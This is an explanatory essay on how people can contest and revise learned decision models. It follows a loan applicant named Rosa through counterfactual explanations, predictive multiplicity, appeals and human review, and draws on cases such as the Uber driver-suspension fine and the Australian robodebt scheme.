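# How people can contest and revise a learned model when they want different things from it

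## What it means to contest a learned model

A learned model is a rule for making predictions or producing text that a computer has fitted to data, rather than one that a person wrote out. Banks use learned models to decide who gets a loan, employers use them to sift job applications, and courts in several American states use them to estimate how likely a prisoner is to reoffend. The person each output concerns, whom researchers call the decision subject, may think it is wrong. Research on contestability covers what the decision subject, the model's owner, its users and the wider public can do about it.

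To contest a learned model is to try to change what it does. Methods from explainable AI, a neighbouring field, are meant to tell people why a model reached its conclusion, but an explanation doesn't change the conclusion. Someone who understands why a bank turned her down for a loan still has no loan, and the bank will treat similar applicants the same way. Contesting a model is easier when the objector claims it gets something wrong that everybody wants it to get right than when she and the model's owner agree about the facts but want the model to do different things.

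### The parts of a decision

Suppose a lender fits a model to its records of past borrowers. The model estimates each new applicant's probability of repayment, and the lender grants the loan if the estimate exceeds 0.8. Rosa, who works in hotels and earns most of her money in summer, gets an estimate of 0.74, so the lender refuses her loan. Five separate things went into that refusal, and she could dispute any one of them while accepting the other four.

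A loan applicant might start by contesting the data the lender holds about her. If her file lists her monthly income as 2,400 when it is 3,100, the lender can correct it, and the same model might then return a score of 0.83.

Or she might dispute what the model predicts, which is whether borrowers repay on schedule. Rosa falls behind every February and catches up by June, so a model of whether borrowers repay in the end could rate her well above 0.8 on the same records. Designers often have to predict something measurable in place of what they care about, and the two can differ. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) cites the known case of health costs, which may capture health needs badly.

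Rosa could also contest the fitted model. Even if the file is correct and people agree on what to predict, the model may work poorly for seasonal workers, perhaps because few of them appear among the past borrowers. To show this, she would need evidence of how seasonal workers actually repaid.

Rosa can also contest the threshold. Let G be what the lender gains when a borrower repays and L what it loses when one defaults. Lending to someone who repays with probability p is profitable on average when pG is greater than (1 − p)L, that is, when p is greater than L/(G + L). A threshold of 0.8 therefore suits a lender that loses as much from one default as it gains from four repaid loans. Rosa may accept this arithmetic but point out that it ignores her interests. If a repaid loan is also worth G to the borrower, and that gain is counted, the total gain becomes 2G and the threshold falls to 4/6,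 or about 0.67. This calculation leaves out the harm a default does to the borrower, which would raise the threshold again. At 0.67 Rosa gets her loan, although no fact about her has changed.

Finally, people can contest the action the lender takes in response to a score. The lender refuses applicants who score below 0.8, but it could offer an applicant with 0.74 a smaller loan, ask for a guarantor or pass the file to a loan officer.

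A *factual objection* is that the model's data or predictions are wrong, judged by a goal the parties share. Rosa's objection about her income is factual because the lender also wants an accurate record. A *goal objection* is that the model predicts the wrong thing, weighs errors wrongly or serves the wrong interests. Her complaint about the threshold is a goal objection, and an audit of the lender's books won't settle it. But the disputed part of a decision doesn't always show which kind of objection someone is making. If the lender set the threshold at 0.8 because it overestimated its losses from default, the threshold is open to factual objection. Similarly, patients might object that a hospital ranks them by predicted cost, which is a poor measure of need. Their objection is factual if the hospital wants to rank them by need, but it is a goal objection if the hospital wants to rank them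 by cost.

### Explanation, justification, recourse and contestation

An explanation describes how a decision came about, while a justification gives reasons for thinking it acceptable by some standard outside the model, such as a law or a policy. *Contestable Camera Cars* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2023) takes this distinction from Henin and Le Métayer, who hold that contestation needs both, because the objector is trying to show that a decision is inappropriate and a description alone cannot settle that. Huang and Grote use "justification" more narrowly, to mean the case for deploying a model at all, which concerns whether it is reliable and fair across everyone it will be applied to. Developers and owners bear the burden of proof for that case, but in a dispute over a single decision the burden falls on the decision subject, who has to find the error herself.

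Recourse is advice on what a person can change about herself to get a better decision next time, such as paying off a credit card and applying again in six months. It assumes the model is correct. Contestation means objecting that the model's conclusion is wrong, in order to get the decision or the model changed. Huang and Grote describe recourse as forward-looking and based on cooperation, and contestation as backward-looking and adversarial, since exposing an error may damage trust in the model's owner or make the owner liable. Confusing the two can lead to bad advice. If Rosa's file understates her income, for example, offering her recourse would mean advising her to earn more, when she already does.

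They also require only enough evidence to trigger a review, not enough to overturn the decision. Rosa's payslips would meet that lower standard. Whether the refusal is overturned depends on the model's output once the lender has corrected her file.

If it does fall, Rosa has won the reversal of one decision. A revision changes the model itself, and many decisions can be reversed without one. In *Conceptualising Contestability*, Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021) describe the Australian scheme now known as robodebt. For four years the government matched welfare payments against tax returns and automatically sent debt notices that pressed recipients to prove they owed nothing. Some appealed to the administrative appeals tribunal, which overturned debts on grounds that applied to the whole scheme, but the scheme continued. The government conceded that the scheme was unlawful and agreed to refunds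 only after a class action, and in the meantime many people had paid without contesting anything.

*Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* (Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues, 2025) defines contestability to cover influence over both immediate outcomes and future decision-making, and proposes a scale for measuring it. The scale rates a system on eight properties, divides each rating by its maximum, and takes a weighted sum to give a score between 0 and 1. Explainability has a weight of 0.30. Openness to contestation, traceability and safeguards have 0.12 each, adaptivity and auditing 0.10 each, and ease of contestation and quality of explanations 0.07 each. The adaptivity rating distinguishes reversing a decision from revising the model: a system that never changes gets 0 points, one that allows one-off corrections gets 1, and one whose developers retrain it in response to feedback gets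 2.

One example from Moreira and colleagues is a bank that automates personal loans. It gives applicants generic reasons, handles appeals internally, often takes more than 30 days over them and does not systematically use what it learns to improve the model. They give the bank a total score of 0.44, although their eight entries add up to 0.513. The weights are a larger concern than this slip, because a fully explained, logged, safeguarded and audited system that accepted no objections and never changed would score 0.71, well above the bank, which does hear appeals. The list of properties is useful as a checklist, but the total can mislead.

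### What a working mechanism needs

An objection gets somewhere only if four things happen.

1. The person learns that there has been a decision and that she can object to it.
2. She has enough information to form grounds for an objection.
3. Someone has a duty to answer her, and the power to act on the answer.
4. If she is right, something changes, and someone checks that the change did what it should.

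Lyons and colleagues found much the same sequence in the public submissions they studied, ending with the person receiving a new outcome. The sequence should also include checking the effects of the change. A lender that corrects Rosa's income has to run her application again, and one that refits its model to improve its estimates for seasonal workers has to check whether its estimates for other people got worse.

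Mechanisms often fail at the early steps. Sarah Myers West surveyed 519 social media users about content removal. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) reports that 245 of them chose not to appeal, some because they did not know how and some because they expected no response. Many of the 230 who did appeal had no instructions to follow or received no reply.

Parking enforcement in Amsterdam does better at providing notice, grounds and a place to complain. Cars with cameras scan number plates and check them against a national register, and a driver who has not paid gets five minutes to do so. A human inspector then looks at four photographs for special circumstances, such as unloading, and if in doubt sends a colleague on a scooter. The owner of the car receives the fine and has six weeks to appeal through a website that shows the photographs, and a separate service will lodge the objection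 for free. But the website is for dealing with fines, so a resident who objects to the filming itself has to complain elsewhere.

### Appeals after the event, and contestability by design

In 2019 the Australian government consulted the public on eight voluntary principles for AI, one of which was contestability. Lyons and colleagues read all 116 published submissions and analysed the 65 that used terms such as "contest", "appeal" or "redress". Most described appealing a decision after it was made to the kinds of body that already review human decisions, starting with the organisation itself and then perhaps an ombudsman, a regulator or a court. The National Australia Bank wanted accountability and liability to apply in the same way to human and automated decisions. A few submissions went beyond appeals to existing bodies. The AI Now Institute, a research body, considered building due process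 into the systems themselves, and Deakin University thought that people might need new institutions to challenge an algorithm's design.

Universities and companies wrote most of the submissions, and Lyons and colleagues warn that the sample does not represent the public, especially not the vulnerable groups that automated decisions tend to harm most. The submissions are better evidence of what organisations that may one day run appeals expect them to involve.

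In *Human intervention in automated decision-making* (2019), Marco Almada proposes a wider approach called "contestability by design". He argues that designers should, at a minimum, build a system so that users and third parties can effectively seek human intervention in its decisions. He also wants a representative sample of stakeholders to take part in the design, which should catch problems early and leave less to contest. In the lending case, seasonal workers would have had a say in the lender's decision to count only on-schedule repayment as repayment.

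In *Put Dialectics into the Machine*, Sarra (2020) argues that the right to contest in European data protection law is more than a right to human intervention or generic opposition to an outcome. Alfrink and colleagues describe his requirement as an exchange of arguments between the decision subject and the people in control. They define a contestable system as one that is open and responsive to human intervention throughout its lifecycle, within a standing procedure that connects the two sides. They also showed a film of an imagined contestable camera car to 17 Amsterdam civil servants who work with AI, and interviewed them. The interviews revealed practical obstacles: who would represent the residents, how the arrangement would fit with the city's existing democratic bodies, and whether the city had the capacity to run it.

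Huang and Grote object that such a broad notion includes justifying the model as a whole, which calls for different information from a complaint about one decision. They have a point when the question is what to tell Rosa about her own refusal. But their definition covers only demands that an individual decision be revoked, and her complaint about the threshold would stand even if the lender had applied its rule to her correctly. People also need a way to object to a model's goals, and an appeal that takes the target and the threshold as given does not provide one.

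### Reasons for letting people contest

The most obvious reason to let people contest a model is that models make mistakes and the people affected are well placed to notice them. A group at Monash University told the Australian consultation that without contestability a failing system can go undetected for long periods. But this reason alone would let the lender ignore every objection, as long as it asked applicants to check their files and hired good auditors. It also gives little support to someone who thinks the model is accurate but its purpose is wrong.

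Vredenburgh (2021), in *The Right to Explanation*, argues that individuals have an interest in "informed self-advocacy", the ability to present their interests and values to decision-makers and adapt their conduct to the rules. This ability matters most in hierarchical institutions that people did not choose to join, and opacity threatens it. She concludes that people have a right to explanations of both the rules and how they produced a decision, and that the burden of providing these explanations is tolerable. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, reply that such a general right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or badly targeted. Huang and Grote accept that explanations impose real burdens, but object that the critics' alternatives, such as having independent institutions vouch for a model's safety, give the individual no role. Rosa's interest in self-advocacy gives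 her a strong claim to be heard by the lender, but it doesn't determine how much weight the lender should then give her interests.

A third argument concerns power. Several of the Australian submissions observed that decision-makers already hold power over decision subjects and that opaque models widen the gap, especially when owners claim the models' workings as trade secrets. One contributor said that being able to review and contest power over other people's lives is fundamental to democracy. A hearing alone does not meet this standard, because a lender that judges every complaint against itself can still decide as it likes. Differences in power can also make contestation go wrong. The Gradient Institute, another contributor, noted that people differ in the knowledge, money and time they can bring to an objection, and Lyons and colleagues cite the AI Now Institute's finding that governments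 have pointed to their appeals processes to resist oversight and reform.

### Contesting a model that nobody can see into

Some learned models are too complex for anyone to say how they reached a particular output. Walmsley (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Value of Transparency*, distinguishes two kinds of transparency. Outward transparency is openness about why an organisation built a system, what it can do and when people are dealing with it, and it requires only honesty. Functional transparency concerns the system's inner workings. Where functional transparency isn't possible, he tentatively suggests that contestability may be a substitute, because a person can challenge a decision as mistaken or unfair without knowing how the model produced it. He sees three ways to make decisions contestable: a human who can overrule the model, feedback from users during development, and a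 system that learns from contested decisions as signals of error.

Some of Rosa's objections support Walmsley's argument. She needs to see her file to show that her income is wrong, and she needs to know that the threshold is 0.8 to dispute it, but she doesn't need to see how the model works for either. Her objection to the fitted model is harder to make. Walmsley himself observes that bias against a group shows up in statistics, while an organisation can usually find a plausible defence for a single discriminatory decision, which is all Rosa has. She cannot tell whether her score of 0.74 reflects late payments or her line of work, and a reviewer who cannot tell either has little basis for judging her objection beyond his own opinion of her.

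Refused applicants have reason to object whether or not the model erred, so an objection alone is poor evidence of an error. Walmsley concedes a similar point about COMPAS, a program that scores prisoners' risk of reoffending, where the state and the defendant have very different goals. He proposes using evidence that an objector cannot simply assert, such as how often parole boards override the score, or whether a borrower repaid on time after the model predicted otherwise. But a lender that refuses everyone at or below 0.8 never finds out which of them would have repaid unless somebody overrules the model and makes the loan. The lender therefore gains a small test of its model if Rosa wins her appeal, but has no way of knowing whether she was right if she loses.

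## What an explanation can and cannot prove about a decision

A lender that can't explain how its model produced 0.74 can still tell Rosa what would have changed the result. A counterfactual explanation states a change in a person's data, ideally the smallest one, that would have reversed the decision. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of an applicant who was denied a loan with an income of £30,000 and would have been offered it with £45,000. A program can find such a change by altering the inputs until the model's output changes, so the lender doesn't have to understand or disclose the model's inner workings.

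"Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box" argues that counterfactuals help people contest decisions as well as plan around them. European data protection law lets people correct inaccurate records, but companies don't have to tell them which records affected a decision, so a person may have to check tens of thousands of items. If the lender rejects Rosa and tells her that an income of 3,000 would have been enough, she knows to check its record of her income. Since she earns 3,100, she can tell that the record is wrong.

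Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, object that Wachter and colleagues' one example of contestation depends on inaccurate or missing data. If Rosa's file had been accurate, she would have learned from the same counterfactual that she needed to earn more, but it would have given her no reason to think the model had drawn the wrong conclusion from her income.

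### Explanations that offend intuition

People usually rely on intuition to find mistakes in what a model has learned. Selbst and Barocas describe a model for predicting pneumonia complications that associated asthma with a lower risk of death. Anyone who knows a little about the two diseases would be suspicious. Asthma patients had done better in the hospital records, but only because they came in earlier and got more attention. In another case, researchers found that a program for telling wolves from huskies relied mainly on whether there was snow in the picture.

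Selbst and Barocas accept that intuition catches obvious errors like these, but they don't trust it much further. Machine learning is valuable partly because it finds true patterns that nobody would have guessed. One study found that employees who had installed their own web browser stayed longer in their jobs, and that pattern can be true even if nobody has a good story about why. People also come up with plausible stories too easily. While writing their article, Selbst and Barocas disagreed about whether the wolves or the huskies were in the snow, and concluded that the story would have been just as convincing with the animals swapped.

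### Errors near the person's case

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that even if an objector's intuitions are correct, an explanation can prove at most an error somewhere near her case. That is not enough to overturn the decision about her.

Rosa's true data is x, and the true probability that someone with that data repays is p(x). The lender knows neither. It has the data on file, x̃, and compares its model's estimate, p̂(x̃), with the threshold τ, here 0.8. Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish four claims Rosa might make, from the strongest ground for reversing the decision to the weakest.

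1. The refusal is *normatively contestable* if Rosa would in fact have repaid.
2. It is *epistemically contestable* if p(x) is above 0.8, so that the lender's own policy, applied to the true data and the true probability, would have given her the loan.
3. It is *somewhere contestable* if the lender would make a mistake of this epistemic kind about someone whose data are close to hers.
4. The model is *somewhere inaccurate* if its estimate is off for someone close to her, even if no decision changes as a result.

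A refusal can be normatively wrong but epistemically right, because someone whose records all point to default might win the lottery and repay, which the lender could not have known. All four claims take the lender's goal and threshold as given, so they don't cover Rosa's complaint that the threshold of 0.8 is too high.

A counterfactual can conflict with the intuition that very similar applicants should get the same decision. Freiesleben and colleagues fitted a decision tree, a model made of nested yes-or-no questions, to a German dataset of 1,000 borrowers. The tree rejected one applicant's request for 1,344 but would have accepted a request for 1,382 from the same person. If both requests deserve the same answer, one of the answers is wrong, but the counterfactual doesn't show which. The lender could remove the inconsistency by refusing both. Freiesleben and colleagues let the tree grow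 without limit to represent overfitting, and its accuracy was 68%, lower than the roughly 70% a lender would get by approving everyone.

They also construct a case in which the model is right to refuse the applicant. Applicants have a single feature x between 0 and 1, their true probability of repayment equals x, and the threshold for approval is 0.5. The model estimates 2x when x is below 0.5 and 2 − 2x otherwise. An applicant at 0.2 gets an estimate of 0.4 and is correctly refused, because her true probability is 0.2. An applicant at 0.26 gets an estimate of 0.52 and receives the loan, although her true probability is only 0.26. The counterfactual that the first applicant would have been approved at 0.26 therefore exposes a real error, which is the approval at 0.26 rather than her refusal.

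LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations, takes many slightly altered versions of a person's data, runs the model on each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. The sign of each weight shows whether a feature raises or lowers the model's estimate for data close to that person's. For the German applicant above, the amount requested had a positive weight of 0.0614, although asking for more money shouldn't make repayment more likely. If the weighted sum fits the model closely enough, such a conflict proves that some nearby estimates are wrong, but not that any decision is. In the constructed case, the model's estimate falls as x rises from 0.5 to 0.7, when it should rise, but the lender correctly approves everyone in that range. Wachter and colleagues add that the sign of a weight can flip depending on how large a neighbourhood the weighted sum covers.

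An anchor is a set of conditions under which the model nearly always makes the same decision for people similar to the applicant. It may conflict with a belief that certain facts are enough to justify the opposite decision. Suppose the model refuses 98% of similar applicants who meet an anchor's conditions, and applicants with large savings should always get a loan. If more than 2% of those applicants have large savings, the model must be wrong about some of them.

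This last result needs a qualification, because the rule in the counterexample that Freiesleben and colleagues give for anchors covers only the applicant's neighbours. If the rule about savings is correct and Rosa herself has large savings, then refusing her is wrong, whatever happens to people near her. The rule and the refusal are enough to prove the error, and the anchor adds nothing. Her difficulty would be persuading the lender that the rule has no exceptions.

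Most models make errors somewhere, so an error in a similar case is weak evidence against a particular refusal. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore look for evidence about the decision itself and propose three kinds: disagreement between equally good models, wrong data about the person, and facts the model never took into account.

### When equally good models disagree

Equally accurate models can give the same person different predictions, which is called predictive multiplicity. Fitting a model involves choices that the data don't settle, and some of them are arbitrary, such as the number that starts the computer's random procedure. The lender could change that number, get an equally accurate model and find that Rosa now scores 0.82. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites earlier work showing that this disagreement is greatest near the threshold and disproportionately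 affects minority groups.

Suppose the lender fits 100 models by the same process, all about equally accurate, and 37 would grant Rosa the loan while 63 would refuse it. Either she should get the loan or she should not. If she should, 63 models are wrong about her, and if she should not, 37 are. So at least 37 of the 100 are wrong whatever the truth is. In general, with the probabilities taken over models that the lender's process might have produced,

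P(wrong decision) ≥ min{P(grant), P(refuse)}.

The estimated lower bound for Rosa is 0.37, assuming that the data on file are correct and that the lender's model is a random draw from the models the process could produce, with no good reason to think it better than the others.

The bound applies to a model drawn at random, before anyone knows what it decides. Rosa knows that the lender's model is one of the 63 that refused her, and those 63 are either all right about her or all wrong. So 0.37 is not the probability that her refusal was a mistake. Complete agreement would not prove the refusal correct either, because if few seasonal workers appear in the lender's records, all 100 models may underrate her in the same way. The estimate also tends to be too low when there are few models, and with only one it is always zero.

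Freiesleben and colleagues count multiplicity among the evidence that can justify a reversal. The bound alone seems too weak to justify one, because it doesn't show which side is wrong, and the lender still needs a policy for doubtful cases. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) suggests that where the disagreement falls relative to the threshold may support resolving ambiguity in the subject's favour, if the institution already has such a principle. Criminal courts, for example, give defendants the benefit of the doubt. A lender with a threshold of 0.8 treats a bad loan as four times as costly as a missed good one, so left to itself it would probably resolve the doubt against Rosa.

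Multiplicity may also be less common than its critics fear. The recidivism study found that the problem depends on how much the models' predictions overlap, and that it can be much milder than worst-case analysis suggests even when many models are available. In medicine, *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) reports that models with more capacity disagree less when the extra capacity makes them more accurate. Combining several models into an ensemble that can abstain also reduced conflicting predictions. A lender could send the abstentions to a loan officer, merge the models that disagree, or choose among them by a criterion other than accuracy, such as fairness.

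When a loan officer makes the final decision, disagreement between models matters only if the score sways the officer. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) points out that research on multiplicity has generally not tested whether scores do sway decision-makers. Its field experiment in college admissions shows how to test this, by randomly choosing which of two equally accurate models supplies the score a reviewer sees.

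### Wrong data and missing facts

A decision based on wrong data is easier to contest. A lender's file may contain an old job, a duplicated debt or a court judgment against someone else with the same name. If Rosa proves that her income is 3,100 and the model then estimates 0.83 for the corrected file, the lender's own rule requires it to grant the loan. This argument assumes that the model is right about the corrected data, which the lender can hardly deny because it relied on the same model to refuse her.

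To make this argument, Rosa needs to see her file and find out what the model predicts for the correct figures. Freiesleben and colleagues call the second *what-if access*, meaning that the lender lets her submit a limited set of alternative inputs and tells her the results. Without it, she could prove that the income in her file was wrong but not that the mistake affected the decision.

People don't necessarily need a counterfactual explanation to discover that a decision was based on incorrect data. Huang and Grote imagine that a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records overstate her debt-to-income ratio. A counterfactual would alert her to the error if it happened to mention that ratio, but the bank might instead tell her that a larger deposit would have been enough. Errors in records tend to be random, so nobody can know in advance which counterfactual would reveal one. Huang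 and Grote suggest a simpler remedy, in which the bank asks Aisha to check the whole record and then runs her application again.

A model can also have accurate data but lack an important fact. A student accused of cheating can produce drafts and a version history that show how the essay developed. Freiesleben and colleagues call such a fact *overruling evidence* if considering it would change the decision. Rosa might have a signed contract for winter work, which would make her much less likely to fall behind in February. The lender's estimate could be right for hotel workers in general but too low for someone with that contract.

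An explanation can help people decide what evidence to bring. Huang and Grote give the example of Yaojun, a vegan whom a hospital's model rates at high risk of chronic fatigue. According to the counterfactual explanation, his rating would have been lower if he were not vegan. This makes sense for most people, because vegan diets often contain less iron and a lack of iron can cause fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, and patients with this condition tend to have too much iron. Once he sees that the rating depends on his diet, he can challenge the assumption that he is low in iron and cite his diagnosis as evidence.

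Freiesleben and colleagues support using such evidence with a proof that a lender with perfect probability estimates can't expect to make more wrong decisions by considering more facts. The proof counts every error equally, which suits a lender that approves applicants whose probability of repaying is above 0.5. The result can fail if the threshold is 0.8. Suppose 100 applicants look identical on file and each has a probability of 0.83 of repaying. The lender approves them all and expects 17 mistakes. New evidence then divides them into 50 with a probability of 0.9 and 50 with a probability of 0.76, and the lender refuses the second group. It now expects 43 mistakes, made up of 5 defaults in the first group and 38 refusals of people who would have repaid. But if a default costs the lender 4 units and refusing someone who would have repaid costs 1, its expected cost has fallen from 68 to 58.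 More evidence lowers the lender's costs on average, but it can leave applicants worse off.

Rosa also faces a practical difficulty, because the lender has no model that includes winter contracts. She has to argue that her own winter contract raises her probability from 0.74 to above 0.8. Freiesleben and colleagues expect such cases to end in negotiation. They think a decision-maker has most reason to listen when its model performs badly or is very uncertain about the person.

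### Proof that a forbidden attribute mattered

A counterfactual is much stronger evidence when the objection is that a decision depended on something it should not have. If an employer would have interviewed an applicant had he been white, with everything else the same, the applicant doesn't need to show that the employer misjudged his ability. Freiesleben and colleagues don't address such ethical objections, since their framework concerns errors as judged by the decision-maker's own standards.

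A counterfactual is often only part of the case against a decision. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder and failed to get low-skill service jobs after taking personality tests. He would first have to establish the counterfactual, that better test results would have got him an interview. He would then have to show that his illness caused the poor results and that it made little difference to his work. He had reports from earlier jobs to support the last point, but another applicant with the same counterfactual might not. Even a clear counterfactual about race proves only that the model treated one person differently. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that counterfactuals don't supply the statistical evidence needed to assess a whole system for bias.

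Many counterfactuals are true of any one refusal, and an employer can choose which to disclose. Telling Behm that he might also have got the job with more work experience would be useful advice, but it wouldn't help him dispute the refusal. Huang and Grote borrow the term *explanation hacking* for choosing explanations that suit the decision-maker. They argue that a person should be able to rely on any counterfactual involving a forbidden attribute, even if a smaller change to something else would also have reversed the decision.

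Checking every combination of changes to a person's attributes takes many tests. A model might reject a black woman, a white woman and a black man with the same qualifications, and accept only a white man. Changing only the black woman's race or only her sex would still lead to rejection, so those two tests would miss the effect of changing both. Three yes-or-no attributes give seven combinations of changes to test, and ten give 1,023.

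### Evidence for a review and evidence for a reversal

Huang and Grote ask only for enough evidence of a serious possibility of error to trigger a review. Freiesleben and colleagues ask for enough to overturn the decision, so the two accounts conflict less than they seem to. If a refusal turns into an approval when the applicant asks for 38 more, a loan officer has good reason to look at the application, even though the change can't show that the applicant deserved the loan. The same seems true of a 37 to 63 split between models. A corrected file that scores above the threshold normally justifies reversal under the lender's own rule. A counterfactual normally justifies reversal too if it changes the outcome by changing only an attribute the law forbids the employer to use. Overruling evidence may meet either standard, depending on how much it changes the estimate.

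### Letting people question the model

Huang and Grote propose that people should be able to test a limited number of their own counterfactuals. Behm could ask what would have happened if his personality test result had been better, and then if he had been of a different race. He would depend less on the employer's choice of explanation and could use things he knows about himself that the employer doesn't.

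Queries are limited partly to protect privacy. With enough answers, an outsider might reconstruct the model or infer sensitive information from it, and the methods for preventing this work only if the number of queries is limited. A strict limit protects other people's data but makes people more likely to miss the query that would have revealed a problem. People could test their strongest suspicions first, or spread their queries across different kinds of information. Huang and Grote think the right balance depends on what is at stake in the decision.

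Another drawback is gaming, where people learn which inputs produce approval and change them without becoming more likely to repay. Huang and Grote warn that already privileged people are better placed to do this, so open access could widen inequality. Wachter and colleagues think reasonable limits on the number of counterfactuals would reduce both gaming and the loss of trade secrets. Requiring proof also helps prevent gaming in disputes over data. Rosa can't get a loan by discovering that an income of 3,100 is enough, because she has to produce payslips. But it doesn't stop the German applicant who learns to ask for 38 more, since anyone can truthfully ask for a larger loan.

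Someone also has to pay to run the service that answers the queries, and the lender has to keep the version of the model it used so that people don't test a different one. Reporting multiplicity requires training many models that all meet the same standards. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that if a decision-maker can't support contestation, it may be questionable whether the decision should be automated at all. They argue that European law arguably already entitles people to these kinds of evidence, but this reading is far from settled. Wachter and colleagues found no explicit link in that law between its provisions on explanation and the right to contest a decision.

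The burden on laypeople is harder to reduce. Yaojun has to know how diet affects iron, how iron affects fatigue and what thalassaemia does, and then see that his diagnosis undermines the prediction. Behm might never have suspected that his illness affected a personality test. Huang and Grote compare him to a patient who knows everything about his own life but can't tell the doctor which part of it is causing his headaches. They suggest giving people a summary of the features that most affect the model's output, and case workers who know the law and the field to help them choose queries. Case workers would be expensive, and they wouldn't help people who never learn that they can object.

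The lender could do some of this work without knowing anything about the person's life or waiting for an objection. It could show every refused applicant her file, run her application through its other models and test the forbidden attributes. Rosa could then save her queries for suspicions that only she would have. But a lender has reasons not to look hard for its own errors, so someone outside the company should be able to repeat its checks.

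## Appeals and human review of single decisions

Rosa's payslips prove that she earns 3,100 a month, but they can't help her get a loan until she shows them to someone who can change the decision. An appeal is a request to reconsider a single decision. European law and some American rules entitle people to have a human hear appeals against certain automated decisions, but the process can go wrong at many points between the refusal and the answer.

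### From notice to outcome

Uber's drivers had trouble at almost every stage. Between 2018 and 2022, the company's software monitored drivers' behavior and customer ratings. It suspended some accounts for suspected fraud, such as taking detours to inflate fares. Low ratings could also lead to suspension, and the Dutch data protection authority says persistently low ratings led to permanent removal. Drivers earned nothing through Uber while locked out.

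To object, a driver first had to know that software had made the decision. The authority found that Uber hadn't told drivers enough about this, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). In a survey the authority published in April 2026, nearly two in five Dutch residents didn't know they could ask for human intervention when an automated system makes a decision about them.

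The next difficulty was getting the evidence. Brahim Ben Ali, who drove for Uber near Lille, says in Swissinfo's *‘I’ll be AI’s worst nightmare’* that he repeatedly asked for his data and was either refused or given only part of it. Uber had disconnected him without explanation after he organised protests in 2019. He suspected that an algorithm had done it, but could not prove this by himself. Paul-Olivier Dehaye, a mathematician whose association PersonalData.IO helped the drivers, says that even finding out where to send a formal request was hard, and that the replies were always incomplete. Both men were campaigning against Uber, and the records that could be used to check their accounts are the ones they were trying to get.

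More than 170 drivers eventually complained together through a French human rights organisation, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, which filed their complaint with the French data protection authority in 2020 and added to it in 2021. The Dutch authority led the investigation because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam, and it fined the company €824,990,000 in August 2026. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the French authority's statement on the case, attributes the fine to the "complete absence of human intervention" in the deactivations. The fine came six years after the complaint and doesn't compensate any driver for lost income. Dehaye's group is preparing a class action to seek that compensation.

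Uber disputes much of this. It told Reuters, in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that it had never automated permanent deactivations, and that its policies included human reviews and a way for drivers to dispute suspensions. It also called the fine disproportionate because only 126 drivers in Europe had lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That figure excludes drivers suspended for suspected fraud and covers only one year of the period. Uber has appealed, and the appeal was the latest development when the law firm Mills & Reeve described the case on 4 November 2026 in *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making*. The courts may well disagree with the authority. PPC Land cites an analysis which found that courts had annulled, or companies were still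 challenging, close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in fines that regulators had announced under the same European law.

An ordinary appeal should be much shorter. The lender's letter would tell Rosa that a model had estimated her chance of repaying, that she could ask for a person to reconsider, where to write and by what date. She would get a copy of her file, find the wrong income and send her payslips. A reviewer would check them, correct the file, run the application again and write to her with the result and the reasons. If the reviewer still refused, the letter would name an outside body that could hear a further appeal. Rosa loses little by waiting two weeks if the lender keeps its terms open, but a suspended driver loses two weeks' earnings even if he wins. An organisation could reduce that loss by delaying a suspension until the review is over, unless the suspected fraud is serious enough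 to make waiting dangerous.

### What makes a review real

Having a person look at a decision isn't enough, as Uber had already found in a separate case. It told the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that members of a risk team in Kraków had manually investigated every signal of possible fraud they received. The court ruled in April 2023 that Uber had failed to show that this was much more than "a purely symbolic act", in the translation in WageIndicator's *April 2023*. Uber, rather than the drivers, therefore had to prove its case about the reviews, which makes sense because only the company knows what its reviewers do.

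The Dutch data protection authority's consultation draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025), tries to explain what a real review involves. It covers the reviewer, the technology, the process and how an organisation governs it. It focuses on people who take part before a decision is final, but the authority considers the same points relevant to reviews after an automated decision. The authority published the final guidance in July 2025.

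The reviewer needs information that the model didn't have. If she sees only the inputs and the score, she can do little except agree or guess. In one of the draft's examples, an algorithm flags a warehouse worker as an underperformer because he clocked in late, and a human assessor notices that he had a dentist's appointment. In another, a misplaced comma makes an ordinary amount look like fraud. An address field may also be blank because the person has a protected address. A reviewer can handle these cases if she can look beyond the form, contact the person, and correct or disregard the data. The draft warns that if assessors can't decide which information is relevant, the decision may still count as solely automated.

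Collecting more information for a review can have drawbacks. According to the draft, asking for it can burden people, privacy law limits what an organisation may collect, and reviewers bring their own biases. A loan officer who calls Rosa about her winter work may learn about the contract, but her accent may also influence his decision.

The reviewer also needs time. If she must close 80 files in an eight-hour day, she has six minutes for each, which is enough to compare a payslip with a file but not to call an employer and wait for a reply. Organisations that automate decisions to save labour have a reason to keep reviews short.

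Authority to depart from the model is harder to guarantee. PPC Land reports that under the Dutch draft, assessors must be able to overrule the algorithm and must do so when a case warrants it. The National Law Review likewise asks whether the reviewer has enough information, authority and ability to depart from the system's recommendation. Formal permission may not be enough. The draft describes an interviewer who thinks a candidate lacks leadership qualities, then learns that an algorithm has given the candidate a 9 based on a cover letter. She can't put her impression into numbers, so she begins to doubt it. Researchers use the term automation bias for giving a machine's output too much weight. Having reviewers write down their own view before they see the score would be a partial remedy.

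The reviewer's employer may also want a particular answer. In the draft's insurance example, an intermediary who decides claims on behalf of insurers tells both the algorithm's designers and the human assessors not to find for policyholders too often. These assessors could have complete files, an hour for each claim and full power to overrule the algorithm, and still not provide a fair review.

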